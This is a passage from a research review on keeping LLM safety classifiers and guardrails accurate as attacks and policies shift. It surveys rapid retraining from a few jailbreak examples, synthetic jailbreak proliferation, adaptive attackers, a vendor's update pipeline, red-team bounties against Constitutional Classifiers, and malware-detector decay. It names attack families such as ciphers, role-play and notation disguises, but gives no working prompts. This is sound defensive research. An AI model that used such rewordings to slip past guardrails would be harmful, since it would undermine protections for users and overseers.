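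All five studies used fixed sets of texts, whereas people who reword blocked requests keep the versions that get through. Kramár and colleagues first built a system in which an attacking model revised its rewording after each failure. The system was not significantly more effective than a single rewrite, so their classifiers were already weak against the first attempt. It is unknown whether the same holds for the strongest guards, because repeated attempts help an attacker more when the first one usually fails.

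## Experiments on retraining with a few new examples

A developer who finds that a new kind of wording gets past the guardrail can label a few requests worded that way and retrain. Several experiments have measured how much accuracy this restores. Between one and ten labelled examples were often enough to catch further requests of the same kind, but the studies reach different conclusions about whether to generate more examples from them with a language model. In most of the experiments the attacker does not react to the update, although a real attacker would.

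### One example from each family of attack

In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) start from the view that developers should watch for new attacks and adapt quickly, because nobody has yet built a guardrail that withstands every attack. They used six published families of attack, including ciphers, harmful requests nested inside another task, and conversations that escalate gradually. For each family, they generated three sets of attacks from 100 harmful aims each, with no aim in more than one set. They used one set for training examples, another for testing on the same version of the attack, and the third for testing on a variant, such as a different cipher.

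Their best method updates the guardrail in four steps:

1. Take one successful attack from each family. (They also tried larger numbers, up to 25.)
2. Ask a language model, Llama 3.1 70B, to summarise the strategy in the example and write a new request that uses it for a different harmful aim. Make up to 1,000 such attempts per family. Peng and colleagues call this "jailbreak proliferation", and it is a form of synthetic expansion.
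3. Retrain Llama Guard 2, a guardrail with 8 billion parameters, on the resulting 5,000 to 6,000 attacks and an equal number of harmless requests from WildChat. The training adjusts a small set of added parameters and leaves the original weights alone, a technique called LoRA.
4. Reset the threshold so that the system refuses the same share of requests as before.

The guardrail protected three language models: GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. With one example per family, the attack success rate fell by 99.6% on the same version of each family and by 93.6% on the variants. This left 0.4% of the earlier successes on the same versions and 6.4% on the variants, a share about 16 times as large.

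The 99.6% depends on very few attacks. The test set had about 1,700 attacks of that kind, 100 per family for each model, leaving out one family that never worked on GPT-4o. Even if all of them had succeeded before the update, the remaining 0.4% would be about seven attacks.

Without synthetic expansion, the retrained guardrail let through 12% of attacks, averaged over both test sets. With 1,000 expansion attempts per family, it let through about 1.3%. In the comparison without expansion, Peng and colleagues repeated the observed example until the dataset was the same size, so the gain comes from variety and not from longer training. Using a more capable generator helped less. Going from the weakest model they tried to the strongest cut the attack success rate by about 40%, and some of the steps in between raised it.

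### Refitting the classifier or patching around it

Peng and colleagues compared retraining with four cheaper updates, all of which also used the synthetic examples.

| Method | What the update changes | Attacks like the examples | Unseen variants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining the guardrail | A small set of added parameters | 99.6% fewer successes from one example | 93.6% fewer |
| Regular expressions (text patterns that block whatever matches) | A list of patterns written by a language model | More than 15 times fewer successes from one example | Loses much more than retraining |
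| Embedding classifier | A linear classifier on a fixed representation | Needs more examples | Loses much more than retraining |
| Few-shot prompting | The guardrail's prompt, which now includes the five most similar known attacks | Needs more examples | Holds up better than patterns or embeddings |
| Defence prompt | A reminder, added to the user's request, of the main model's principles | Needs more examples | Sometimes works better than on the original version |

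The regular expressions show how a method performs if it learns only the wording of an attack. A pattern written for one version of an attack catches other attacks that contain the same strings, whatever their aim, and misses variants that lack them. Training the embedding classifier is like refitting only the last layer of a model while keeping its representation fixed. That representation came from a small general-purpose model that had not been trained to recognise harm, which may be why the classifier did worse than the retrained guardrail.

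The ranking of the defences also depends on the synthetic examples. Without any, the defence prompt beat both retraining and regular expressions. More examples helped the defence prompt little, but they roughly halved the attack success rate for regular expressions and the embedding classifier, and cut it by a factor of nine for retraining. A developer who can't generate good examples therefore has less reason to prefer retraining.

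### Learning the form instead of the aim

In step 3, every training example in the new form is harmful, and the harmless examples come from ordinary chat. A classifier can therefore separate them by form alone, as the one in the earlier example separated rude requests from polite ones. For a cipher, this may cause few false alarms, because few people send harmless requests in cipher. Other families imitate tasks that people bring to a chatbot every day for harmless reasons, so the classifier may flag those harmless requests too.

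The test for false positives would barely detect a retrained guardrail's tendency to block harmless requests that have the same form as an attack. Peng and colleagues measured refusals on WildChat after its creators had filtered out inappropriate content. If one in 1,000 harmless requests had the same form as an attack and the retrained guardrail blocked them all, the refusal rate would rise by only 0.1 percentage points. Resetting the threshold could offset even that increase by letting some other requests through. The harmless training examples also came from WildChat, and Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the refusal rate is low partly because the guardrail adapted to that dataset.

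Some of the synthetic examples were also mislabelled. Peng and colleagues write that the generator often failed to produce a faithful version of the attack. One request that was supposed to ask for weapon instructions instead asks how to make a device that warns the community of an emergency, yet it kept the original request's harmful label in the training set. The method still worked on this benchmark, but the test didn't include emergency-planning questions, and the people who ask them are the ones this kind of mislabelling would harm.

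### Updating one request at a time

*Rapid Response* assumes that someone can tell afterwards which answers were harmful, and takes its examples from those. In *AdaptiveGuard*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) worked with an Australian toll-road company that has a customer-service chatbot, and looked for a way to start the update automatically. They first tested an existing guardrail on unfamiliar forms of harmful requests. Llama Guard 8B caught 72% of 100 harmful requests in plain language, but only 50%, 20% and 12% of the same requests after three published attack methods had changed their form.

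Their own guardrail is a small version of GPT-2 with 137 million parameters. It stores the average representation of the safe requests and of the unsafe requests in its training data. For each new request, it computes the Mahalanobis distance from the request's representation to the nearer average. This distance gives more weight to deviations in directions where the training data vary little. If the distance exceeds that of 99% of the training requests, the system treats the request as out-of-distribution and starts an update.

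This trigger caught 95.5% of 1,050 harmful requests altered by ten attack methods, with a precision of 96.8%. These figures imply that it also fired on about 33 of the 954 plain-language requests in the test, or 3.5%. At that rate, it would fire about 3,500 times in the earlier example of 100,000 requests with 100 harmful ones, and nearly all of those requests would be harmless. An unusual request isn't necessarily harmful, so someone still has to supply the labels.

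For each attack method, Yang and colleagues gave AdaptiveGuard about 50 altered requests one at a time, updating it with LoRA after each, and measured its recall on 50 others from the same method. AdaptiveGuard reached its best recall after a median of 2 updates, compared with 4 for Llama Guard under the same procedure. It took longest on encoded text and requests translated into Zulu. Its faster adaptation may come partly from its original training, which included 17,176 jailbreak prompts from a public collection as examples of unusual input.

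To check whether the updates had made the guardrail forget its earlier training, Yang and colleagues also tested it on the 954 plain-language requests. AdaptiveGuard had a median F1 of 85%, and Llama Guard 8B had 80%. When they retrained all of AdaptiveGuard's weights instead of using LoRA, it caught every altered request, but its F1 fell to 80%.

The fully retrained guardrail may simply have been blocking almost everything. It had an F1 between 80.0% and 80.1% on all ten attack methods, and 640 of the 954 requests are harmful. If "harmful" is the positive class, a program that blocks every request has a recall of 100%, a precision of 67% and an F1 of 80.3%. AdaptiveGuard with LoRA scored five points higher than that, so it must have learned to let at least some harmless requests through.

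However, all the harmless test requests were in plain language, and all the requests used for the updates were harmful. A guardrail that learned to treat every unfamiliar form as unsafe would therefore reach 100% recall with no drop in performance on the harmless requests. In a further test, Yang and colleagues updated a single guardrail on all ten attack methods in sequence, and it reached 100% recall on each one. They conclude that it also still detects earlier attacks, but they describe measuring recall only on the method it had just learned.

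### A few positives among many negatives

Harmless examples are plentiful, so a developer with very few harmful examples must choose between training on all the harmless ones and using only an equal number. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025) compared these options in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*. They trained probes to recognise spam emails and dishonest answers from a language model, which aren't misuse but present the same imbalance. Each probe was trained on 1 to 10 positive examples, with either 1,750 negatives (340 for dishonesty) or as many negatives as positives.

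Training with many negatives worked better than training with few. Averaged over the five best kinds of probe, recall at a 1% false-positive rate was 9.3 percentage points higher for spam and 3.4 points higher for dishonesty. With 50 to 150 positives, the advantage for spam shrank to 1.5 points. A linear probe's training loss gives each class the same total weight, so the many negatives don't outweigh the few positives. With 5 positives and 1,750 negatives, each positive counts 350 times as much as a negative. The probe also learns from the negatives how much ordinary text varies, which it can't learn from five emails.

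The advantage did not carry over reliably to a new source. On text-message spam, the probes with many negatives had slightly higher AUC with 1 to 10 positives, but their recall was 3.1 points lower. With 50 to 150 positives, both AUC and recall were lower. A probe that has learned exactly what ordinary office email looks like may draw its boundary too close to that email.

Tyagi and Heimersheim also kept only the texts for which the language model itself could give the right answer when asked. The model's representation therefore already contained the distinction the probe had to find, and in that case the theory of refitting a last layer predicts that few labels suffice. Larger models needed fewer positive examples, with some exceptions, which fits the idea that a better representation leaves less to learn from the labels.

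Another experiment tested synthetic expansion, using GPT-4o-mini to write new spam emails from the real ones. Doubling the number of positives this way raised recall by 10.4 points on average, about as much as doubling the number of real examples would have. Increasing the number of positives ten or twenty times made the probes worse, especially when there were very few real emails to start from.

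### Borrowing real examples from old rules

A developer can also search the old labelled data for similar texts. In *Improving Few-shot Generalization of Safety Classifiers via Data Augmented Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, Balashankar, Ma and colleagues (2023) studied the case in which a new safety rule has only five known examples. They added the 100 most similar examples from the old rules and trained on all 105. They avoided generating text because they considered it too expensive to repeat for every new rule.

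The classifier was PaLM, a Google language model with 62 billion parameters. They left the model unchanged and trained only about 50,000 numbers placed in front of its input, a method called prompt tuning. One task was to rate actions from very bad to very good. Its examples fall under five moral rules, and the researchers treated each in turn as the new one. The F1 scores below are averages over the five rules:

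| Training | F1 on the new rule |
|---|---|
| Old rules only | 22.9% |
| Prompt tuning on 5 new examples | 23.4% |
| Prompt tuning on 5 new and 100 random old examples | 24.2% |
| Retraining all weights on 5 new and 100 similar old examples | 31.5% |
| Prompt tuning on 5 new and 100 similar old examples | 37.4% |

Random old examples added almost nothing, which shows that the choice of examples matters more than their number. Adding more than 100 similar ones brought diminishing gains. The old examples also made the scores more consistent. When the five new examples were closest to the old data, prompt tuning alone scored between 9% and 18%, and with 100 similar old examples it scored between 33% and 35%. Even the best result is well short of the 53.2% that a classifier trained on plenty of data from all five rules reached.

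On a second task, recognising toxic comments, the average AUC rose from 0.73 to 0.89. Some of the rules in this task overlap heavily. For example, a comment that breaks the rule on obscenity usually breaks the one on insults too. But the AUC for threats, which overlap little with anything else, also rose, from 0.71 to 0.89.

Old labels can be useful under a new rule in the first task because the question (how good or bad is this action?) stays the same for every rule and only the subject changes. This is much closer to covariate shift than to a change of policy. If a new rule had reversed the labels of some old texts, the old examples most similar to the new ones would have been the most misleading.

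### Why the studies disagree about synthetic examples

Peng and colleagues got better results by adding a thousand synthetic examples per real one, while Tyagi and Heimersheim got worse results by adding ten per real one. The two experiments use the same name for their technique but differ in almost every other way.

| | Peng and colleagues | Tyagi and Heimersheim |
|---|---|---|
| Real examples | 1 per family of attack | 1 to 10 emails |
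| Generator | Llama 3.1 70B | GPT-4o-mini |
| Classifier | Guardrail with 8 billion parameters, adjusted with LoRA | Probes on fixed activations |
| How they kept variety | A different harmful aim for each new example | Instructions to be diverse, and rejection of exact duplicates |
| Best amount | The maximum, 1,000 attempts per family | 2 to 3 times the real number |

The most important difference is probably what the new examples had to cover. Attacks in one family share a recognisable form, so one example contains most of what the classifier must learn, and changing the aim each time teaches it that the aim can vary. Spam has no common form, so emails modelled on three real ones cover only a small part of it, and writing more of them will not add the kinds of spam that the three did not suggest.

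A simple calculation shows how the value of such examples runs out. If $m$ examples all derive from the same real one and any two of them have correlation $c$, their average is as informative as

$$\frac{m}{1+(m-1)c}$$

independent examples. With $c = 0.5$, twenty examples are worth 1.9 independent ones, and a million are worth 2. Tyagi and Heimersheim did find that some of the generated emails were very similar to each other, which they call "data collapse".

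Correlation explains why the gains stop, but for the probes to get worse, the synthetic examples must also be wrong in some consistent way. Tyagi and Heimersheim suspect that the probes learned the generator's style. With twenty synthetic positives for every real one, GPT-4o-mini had written 95% of the positives, while all of the negatives were real emails, so the generator's style predicted the label almost perfectly in training. Fomin found the same shortcut problem in collections of real datasets, but here the developer introduced it by adding synthetic examples.

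This hurt some probes more than others, and the differences support the explanation. It did the most harm to a probe that compares each text with the average of the positive examples, because at that ratio the average comes almost entirely from synthetic examples. Probes on the features of a sparse autoencoder kept improving up to a ratio of twenty. Training these probes sets most feature weights to zero, which may have removed some of the features that carry style.

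The generator's style did not appear to hurt the guardrail in *Rapid Response*, but the test may have been unable to reveal such harm. Some of the six families use a language model to write the attack, so the test attacks were partly in a machine's style, while the harmless requests came from people. A guardrail that had learned to recognise machine-written requests would have done well. A developer can check for this by having the same generator rewrite harmless requests and measuring how many the updated guardrail blocks.

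### When the policy is new

When a policy changes, the direct remedy is to relabel the old examples. Several recent guardrails instead take the policy text as part of their input, so an operator can change the rules without retraining. In *DynaGuard*, Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues (2026) built guardrails that judge a text against a policy written by the user.

The approach tries to turn concept shift into covariate shift. Revising the policy changes $P(y \mid x)$, but $P(y \mid x, \pi)$, the probability that request $x$ breaks a policy with text $\pi$, can stay the same because it depends only on the meaning of the request and the policy. A new policy is then a new input, and the classifier still needs something similar in its training data, as it does for a new wording.

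The most obvious failure is that the guardrail ignores the policy. If nearly all training examples on a subject have the same answer, the policy text adds little information, and the guardrail can memorise what to block. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026), a paper on image guardrails, prevents this with matched pairs that contain the same image twice, once with a policy that blocks it and once with a policy that allows it. A guardrail that ignores the policy gives the same answer both times, so it gets one of the two wrong. The training set has 1,908 such pairs and includes reworded policies so that the guardrail can't memorise their phrasing either.

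It is less clear how well such training carries over to unfamiliar policies. *UniGuard* (2026) added policy texts to the training of a small guardrail. The guardrail's score rose from 64.8 to 70.3 on a benchmark with policies from the same domain but barely changed on two other benchmarks. *Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance* (2025) reports a more favourable result for a guardrail that checks whether web agents follow a policy. When one of five domains at a time was held out of training, accuracy was about 93% on the training domains and 90.8% on the held-out domain.

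The two findings are compatible if the held-out domain resembled the others in format and kind of rule, while the benchmarks in *UniGuard* differed in both. Neither experiment tested the hardest case, in which the new policy allows something that every earlier policy forbade. The matched pairs are more relevant preparation for that case because they include texts for which either label can be correct.

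### Training for consistency without new labels

A rewording that keeps the meaning should also keep the label, so a developer can train on rewordings without knowing their labels. Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, trained six guardrails to give the same score to different phrasings of a text. The assumption that these phrasings share a label relates the old texts to the new ones, which is the sort of prior knowledge that the impossibility theorems require before unlabelled examples can help. Their guardrails judge a chatbot's answers, and they paraphrased those answers, not the requests.

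A small language model, Qwen 1.5 4B, wrote the paraphrases and then discarded those that had changed the meaning. Between 36% and 75% of the answers that a guardrail had confidently classified as unsafe had at least one remaining paraphrase that it classified as safe. Several of these percentages are round numbers, such as 50%, 60% and 75%, which suggests that few answers were confidently classified as unsafe.

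For each group of paraphrases, the method trains the guardrail to move every score, the probability that an answer is safe, towards a single target. Pinneri and Louizos found that using the mean as the target made guardrails more consistent but less accurate, because it pushed scores upwards until some guardrails classified nearly everything as safe. Their own rule chooses the target by checking whether a few unusually high or low scores skew the group. For example, if a guardrail gives five versions of an answer scores of 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.60 and 0.95, the mean is 0.40. The high scores are the unusual ones, so the rule uses the 25th percentile, 0.15.

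The results for the larger guardrail in each family are below. The flip rate is the share of answers with at least one paraphrase that changes the verdict, averaged over three groups of answers (confidently unsafe, ambiguous and confidently safe).

| Guardrail | Flip rate before and after | Accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 44.5%, then 24.7% | 72.5%, then 74.5% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 8B | 27.9%, then 9.1% | 80.8%, then 82.9% |
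| ShieldGemma 9B | 29.8%, then 15.7% | 47.7%, then 49.1% |

After training, ShieldGemma changed its verdict about half as often but was still wrong on more than half of the test answers, so greater consistency did not make it accurate. The method can also make a guardrail consistently wrong. Suppose the five scores are 0.05, 0.40, 0.85, 0.90 and 0.95. The low scores are the unusual ones, so the rule takes the 75th percentile, 0.90. If the answer is harmful, the guardrail had classified two of its five versions correctly, and training teaches it to get those wrong too.

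This weakness matters most for adversarial rewording, where the versions a guardrail misses can easily outnumber the ones it catches. One label for each group of paraphrases is enough to solve the problem. Someone who knows that the original request is harmful can train the classifier to label every faithful rewording "harmful", without a rule for choosing the target.

Pinneri and Louizos also tested styles that were absent from training, such as legal prose and imitations of Shakespeare. They conclude that the gains carry over, but the results for individual guardrails are mixed. Llama Guard 3 8B changed its verdict less often on answers it had called unsafe (37%, down from 58%) but more often on answers it had confidently called safe (10.0%, up from 6.5%). Granite Guardian also changed its verdict more often on answers it had confidently called safe (26.9%, up from 18.9%). Training on ordinary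 paraphrases seems to give only partial protection against unusual styles.

### Attackers who respond to the update

In *Rapid Response*, the researchers chose the variants of each attack family before they updated any guardrail, so the 93.6% is an average over variants that nobody had selected for getting past the new version. An attacker who tries several variants and keeps one that works does better. If ten rewordings all worked before the update and each independently has a 6.4% chance of still working, there is a 48% chance that at least one does. Peng and colleagues recognise that attackers who know how the guardrail adapts may design attacks to exploit that process.

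A few experiments have started to include such an attacker. In *AgentPolicyForge*, Shang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained a guardrail for agents whose operators set rules about which tools the agents may use and when. An attacking model wrote requests using an archive of strategies, and the agent's tool calls ran in a simulated environment. The researchers used the recorded outcome, as well as a model's reading of the text, to label whether a call broke the policy. They then retrained the guardrail on a balanced set of these examples and repeated the process.

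Training helped even with a fixed archive, and updating the archive between rounds lowered attack success further. The final guardrail cut attack success by 40% to 44% compared with an agent that had only been given the policy as an instruction, and it rejected fewer harmless requests. More than half of the successful attacks therefore remained. This result isn't comparable to the 99.6% in *Rapid Response*, which has a different baseline and a different kind of system, but it is a reminder that attacks don't have to repeat what the guardrail has just seen.

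*DARWIN* (Qi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also retrains a guardrail in every round against an evolving attacker, and it reports an average recall of 95.0% on nine benchmarks. It disguises harmless requests as well as harmful ones, which *Rapid Response* and *AdaptiveGuard* do not, and this removes the incentive to block every request in a given disguise.

Even a guardrail that adapts after one example lets that first example through. Peng and colleagues argue that rapid updates suit cases where a single failure does little damage, or where an attacker needs a long series of answers to cause harm. Where one answer could do serious damage, they consider rapid updates insufficient on their own. In those cases, the number of examples matters less than the time between the first successful attack and its discovery. None of these experiments measures that time, because the researchers already know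 which requests are attacks.

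## Evidence from deployed guardrails, spam filters and malware detectors

Someone has to notice the attacks that get past a deployed guardrail, then decide what to add to its training data, because its developer receives no labelled sample of them. A few vendors have published descriptions of how they do this or how they have tried to make it unnecessary. Android malware researchers have studied the same problem for more than a decade.

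### A guardrail that learns from live failures

Sangfor Technologies, a security company in Shenzhen, sells a guardrail to businesses that run chatbots. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the system that has updated this guardrail since April 2026. Ming was an intern at Sangfor and two co-authors work there, so the paper is a vendor's account of its own product.

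Sangfor's guardrail is a language model with 1.7 billion parameters. The company trained the first version on about 200,000 records in Chinese and English, most of which its own security staff had made. Closing a new gap by hand took 40 to 90 hours, and the staff closed at most three or four a month.

The new system sorts failures into two kinds. In the first, a familiar harmful aim comes in an unfamiliar form, which is usually covariate shift over texts. In the second, the form is ordinary but the training data never covered the subject, for example help with gambling. This is covariate shift if the policy always prohibited the subject, and concept shift if a client or regulator has only now asked for the prohibition. Each update has five steps:

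1. Staff confirm that a new threat is getting through. They write a description of it and attach at least 30 examples, which takes about two hours.
2. Language models write about 4,000 new samples, half harmful and half harmless. For a new form, they derive rewriting rules from the examples and apply them to plainly worded requests whose labels Sangfor already knows. For a new subject, they imitate the examples and also write harmless requests on the same subject, such as ones that discourage gambling.
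3. Another model checks each label against the staff's description and sends faulty samples back.
4. The deployed guardrail classifies every sample eight times. The system keeps all the hard samples, meaning those that the guardrail ever gets wrong or judges with an average confidence of 0.8 or less. It keeps only some of the easy ones, so 50% to 70% of the batch remains.
5. The system trains a new version from the original base model on everything retained from all rounds. It releases this version if F1 on the new threat is at least 95% and no earlier threat has lost more than 5 points. If F1 is below 90%, it generates new data. In the remaining cases it adds a stage of reinforcement learning. After two failures, staff take over.

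The second step avoids a weakness of the experiment by Peng and colleagues, in which every training example in a new form was harmful. Here, half of the samples in the new form are harmless, and the same language models write both halves, so neither the form nor the models' writing style alone predicts the label.

Sangfor has a pool of over 50,000 harmful and over 50,000 harmless requests. When it rewrites them in a new form, each rewritten request keeps the label of its original. The system discards any harmful request that could pass for an innocent historical or literary discussion once rewritten, because the original label would no longer fit.

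### What six updates restored

Ming and colleagues followed six threats in detail. They tested each version on real customer traffic, excluding the examples that had triggered the update. The last column gives the result for AdaptiveGuard, Yang and colleagues' guardrail, which starts an update when a request looks unusual.

| Threat, in order of appearance | What was new | F1 just before its update | F1 just after | F1 after all six updates | AdaptiveGuard |
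|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests in classical Chinese | Form | 72.7% | 96.7% | 96.2% | 93.6% |
| False claims about territory | Content | 24.6% | 99.0% | 99.1% | 18.8% |
| Physical-harm misinformation | Content | 70.0% | 99.2% | 99.2% | 70.1% |
| Help with gambling | Content | 60.0% | 98.6% | 98.2% | 86.4% |
| Role-play | Form | 87.3% | 98.4% | 97.9% | 94.5% |
| Mathematical notation | Form | 68.7% | 97.0% | 97.0% | 92.5% |

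Four of the updates took about 16 hours, and the two that needed reinforcement learning took about 24. These times include the two hours of staff time but not the time before anyone noticed the threat. The guardrail retained its earlier training. Its F1 on six public benchmarks changed by between −0.2 and +3.0 points from the first version to the last.

AdaptiveGuard scored 18.8% on false claims about territory because such a claim can appear in an ordinary question without its form looking unusual. Its detector never flagged this threat or physical-harm misinformation, so AdaptiveGuard never learned them. On the other four threats, the detector flagged only 20% to 60% of the batch, but Ming and colleagues still trained AdaptiveGuard on the whole batch.

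Training on one threat only slightly improved detection of the next. F1 on mathematical notation rose from 58.0% to 68.7% over the first five updates, which covered other threats, and then to 97.0% after the update on mathematical notation itself. In the theory of adaptive attackers, these threats are mostly separate wordings, and each needs its own labelled examples.

The updates also show that pooling old and new data can be safe when the model can learn to tell them apart. Each update added 2,000 to 2,800 samples to a training set that, judging by the stable benchmark scores, still contained the original 200,000 records. In the earlier worked example, old labels on this scale outweighed 30 new ones because the classifier could not distinguish old requests from new ones with the same score. Sangfor retrains all of the model's weights, so its model can learn to represent the new requests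 differently.

Over the first two months, 15 threats needed an update, and the system resolved 14 without further help. The other was an attack in a language with little training data. The models that generate synthetic samples are weak in such languages, so the samples were poor, and staff took over after the system failed twice.

Ming and colleagues also conclude that their small guardrail does better than other companies' guardrails, which have up to 9 billion parameters. The evidence for this is weaker. Llama Guard 3 scored 0.9% on false claims about territory, but Sangfor's harm categories follow the legal requirements where it operates, and an American company has little reason to prohibit the same statements. Ming and colleagues also tested the guardrails on attacks generated with three published methods. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard 8B, which had no updates, scored 96.9% on role-play and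 91.4% on mathematical notation, compared with 97.1% and 92.4% for Sangfor's final version. The gap was large only on classical Chinese, at 61.1% against 94.0%.

### Errors in opposite directions

A new threat doesn't always lower recall. Before any updates, the guardrail made opposite errors on role-play and gambling:

| | Recall before | False-positive rate before | Recall after | False-positive rate after |
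|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play | 97.4% | 66.9% | 97.7% | 1.7% |
| Help with gambling | 42.6% | 17.8% | 98.9% | 1.5% |

The first guardrail blocked nearly every role-play request, including harmless ones, but allowed more than half of the harmful gambling requests. The F1 scores don't show this difference. Role-play looked like the smaller problem because its F1 before the update was 84.1%. However, the reported figures imply that about two thirds of the role-play test set was harmful, so a program that blocked everything would have had an F1 of about 80%.

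The guardrail needed harmless role-play requests in its training data. Adding more harmful ones would not have helped, because it already caught them. A team that looks only for attacks that got through would not have found that the guardrail was wrongly flagging harmless requests.

The direction of the error also affects which samples to keep. The hard samples for gambling are mostly harmful and those for role-play are mostly harmless, so training on hard samples alone overcorrects the guardrail. The system therefore adds back easy samples, more of them from the class the guardrail already handles well. On gambling, F1 was 98.6% with this mixture and 90.1% with hard samples alone. When Ming and colleagues reversed the mixture, the false-positive rate on gambling rose from 1.5% to 8.0%.

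For role-play, the reported F1 with hard samples alone is 89.4%, which is identical to the reported recall. That recall and the false-positive rate imply an F1 of about 93.6%, so the loss was probably about 5 points, not the claimed 9. Reversing the mixture lowered the role-play score by only about one point. Training on all 4,000 samples did about as well as the selected mixture on both threats (97.3% on gambling and 98.5% on role-play), so the main benefit of the selection is a smaller training set.

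### Covering the rewordings before release

Sangfor trains on a new wording after it appears, whereas Anthropic tried to cover as many wordings as possible in advance when training its Constitutional Classifiers. A language model wrote synthetic requests and answers from the policy, and Sharma and colleagues created more examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and applying known families of attack. Recall generally rose with the number of these transformations, the amount of training data and the size of the classifier. In dataset shift terms, the transformations widen the source distribution so that it covers more of the later rewordings.

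Sharma and colleagues tested a prototype by offering up to $15,000 for a "universal" attack, meaning a single strategy that works on nearly every question in a field. They invited 405 participants, of whom about 183 were active. Participants had to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. From usage logs, the researchers estimate that participants spent about 4,700 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,200 to 7,400.

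None of the 113 reports obtained answers to all ten questions, even when an answer needed only half the detail that an unrestricted model gives. Nine reports succeeded on more than six questions by that standard. When an answer had to match the full detail, no participant succeeded on more than six questions, even when all of that participant's reports were combined.

That prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, so it was not usable as a product. The increase of 0.38 percentage points in refusals, given at the start, is for a later version with a narrower policy on chemical weapons. That version increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%, and Sharma and colleagues tested it only with automated attacks. A third version, which combined the improved method with the prototype's wider policy, refused about 1.7% of traffic. It blocked more of the recorded attacks than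 the prototype did, but the participants had been trying to get past a different system.

In the recorded attacks, successful rewordings also often changed the request. Even a model with no safety training gave harmful answers to only about 16% of a random sample of the attacks. Sharma and colleagues think that participants had altered the meaning of their questions to get past the classifiers. Many of the best-scoring reports either reworded a question until it looked innocuous or drew out very long answers that matched the marking scheme because of their length. The researchers consider many of these answers much less useful than their scores suggest.

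Cunningham and colleagues continued the testing and compared four successive designs. They counted an attack as high-risk if it got answers to more than five of eight questions, each with at least half the full detail.

| Design | High-risk attacks found | Attempts | Real traffic refused | Cost of the classifiers (first design = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100 |
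| Exchange classifier, which reads request and answer together | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Small exchange classifier in front of a larger one | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 28 |
| Linear probe in front of a classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The switch to an exchange classifier also shows a limit of retraining. More labelled examples won't enable an output classifier to detect a disguise that depends on the question, because it reads only the answer.

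The last design clearly uses less compute, but its gain in robustness is less certain. If it were no more robust than the first, testers would have found an average of 3.7 high-risk attacks in 198,000 attempts, with a 12% chance of finding at most one. The questions and payments also changed between some tests. Testers found no universal attack on the last design in about 1,700 hours. Testers in the paid programme found none on the third design either, but experts outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

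Attacks that get past the classifiers can also make the model's answers less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues applied two attacks from the families that had worked against the first design to a set of difficult science questions. Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% of the questions correctly without an attack, but only 49% and 32.3% under the two attacks. This supports the argument that useful rewordings are limited in number, although the gap between the two attacks suggests that a determined person could find one that reduces accuracy less.

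### How fast a frozen detector decays

Neither Anthropic paper shows how a classifier performs after several years without updates. The spam experiments by Dalvi and colleagues simulated spammers' reactions, but there are records of how real Android malware changed. The public archive AndroZoo stores apps with the date each one appeared and the number of antivirus programs that flag it.

Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018) argued in *TESSERACT* that two errors in experimental design had inflated the early F1 scores, of up to 0.99, that made malware detection look solved. Temporal bias arises when researchers split apps at random, because a detector may then train on apps from 2016 and be tested on apps from 2014. Spatial bias arises when the mix of apps in the data, such as the share that is malware, differs from the mix in real use. Their evaluation framework requires test data that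 is newer than the training data and has a realistic mix of apps.

A malware detector's scores can drop sharply when it is tested on apps newer than its training data. In *Continuous Learning for Android Malware Detection*, Chen, Ding and Wagner (2023) trained a detector on one year of apps, and its F1 score fell from 0.99 to 0.76 within six months.

Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *LAMDA*, extended the record to 2025 with over a million apps. They trained four kinds of detector on apps from 2013 and 2014 and never updated them. The best of the four on current apps, a method that combines many decision trees, had these results:

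| Apps tested | Malware missed | Harmless apps flagged | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final months of 2013 and 2014, held out of training | 1.7% | 2.7% | 97.5% |
| 2016–2017 | 50.5% | 1.9% | 59.5% |
| 2018–2025 | 64.1% | 1.3% | 47.2% |

The detector eventually missed most malware, but it did not flag more harmless apps. This fits the model of data under attack described earlier, in which the adversary changes the malicious items and the legitimate ones stay much the same. An operator who watches only the false-positive rate would not notice the decline.

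The decay was also uneven. F1 fell sharply between 2016 and 2017, partly recovered from 2019 to 2022, and fell again between 2023 and 2024. A detector can therefore look stable for years and then fail within months.

Haque and colleagues left out every app that only one to three antivirus programs flagged. These disputed apps are probably harder to classify, so the error in real use may be higher than they measured.

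Using more kinds of evidence helped in some periods. Kamol, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *McNdroid*, described 858,859 apps by the contents of the app file, the app's behaviour in a test environment, and which parts of its code call which others. With the file contents alone, the F1 of a detector of the same type fell from 91.6% on current apps to 40.3% on somewhat later ones and 35.7% on the latest. The best combination of evidence scored 92.6%, 39.7% and 47.9%, which was 12 points better than file contents alone on the latest apps but no better on the somewhat later ones.

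On the latest apps, the detector that used only file contents still had an AUC of 84%. It often ranked malware above harmless apps even though it classified them poorly, so resetting the threshold might recover some of the lost performance. Choosing the new threshold would require labels for recent apps.

The closest record for text, *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025), is much shorter. It contains 3,900 jailbreak prompts and 19,650 harmless requests dated from February to December 2023. A detector trained on the first month missed 0.2% of the jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. This is a far smaller loss than for malware, but the data probably understate the problem. Piet and colleagues assume that attackers don't know about the detector or adapt to it. They also reconstructed part of the timing from users' votes on a website that listed jailbreaks, so popular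 old prompts keep reappearing. The dataset contains only general-purpose prompts that people share and reuse, not requests that someone rewords for a single question.

### How many labels a month keep a detector current

Chen and colleagues measured how a small, steady supply of labels affects a detector's performance. They first train the detector on one year of labelled apps. Each month, it selects a fixed number of new apps for an analyst to label, an approach called active learning. It is then retrained on the larger set and tested on the next month's apps.

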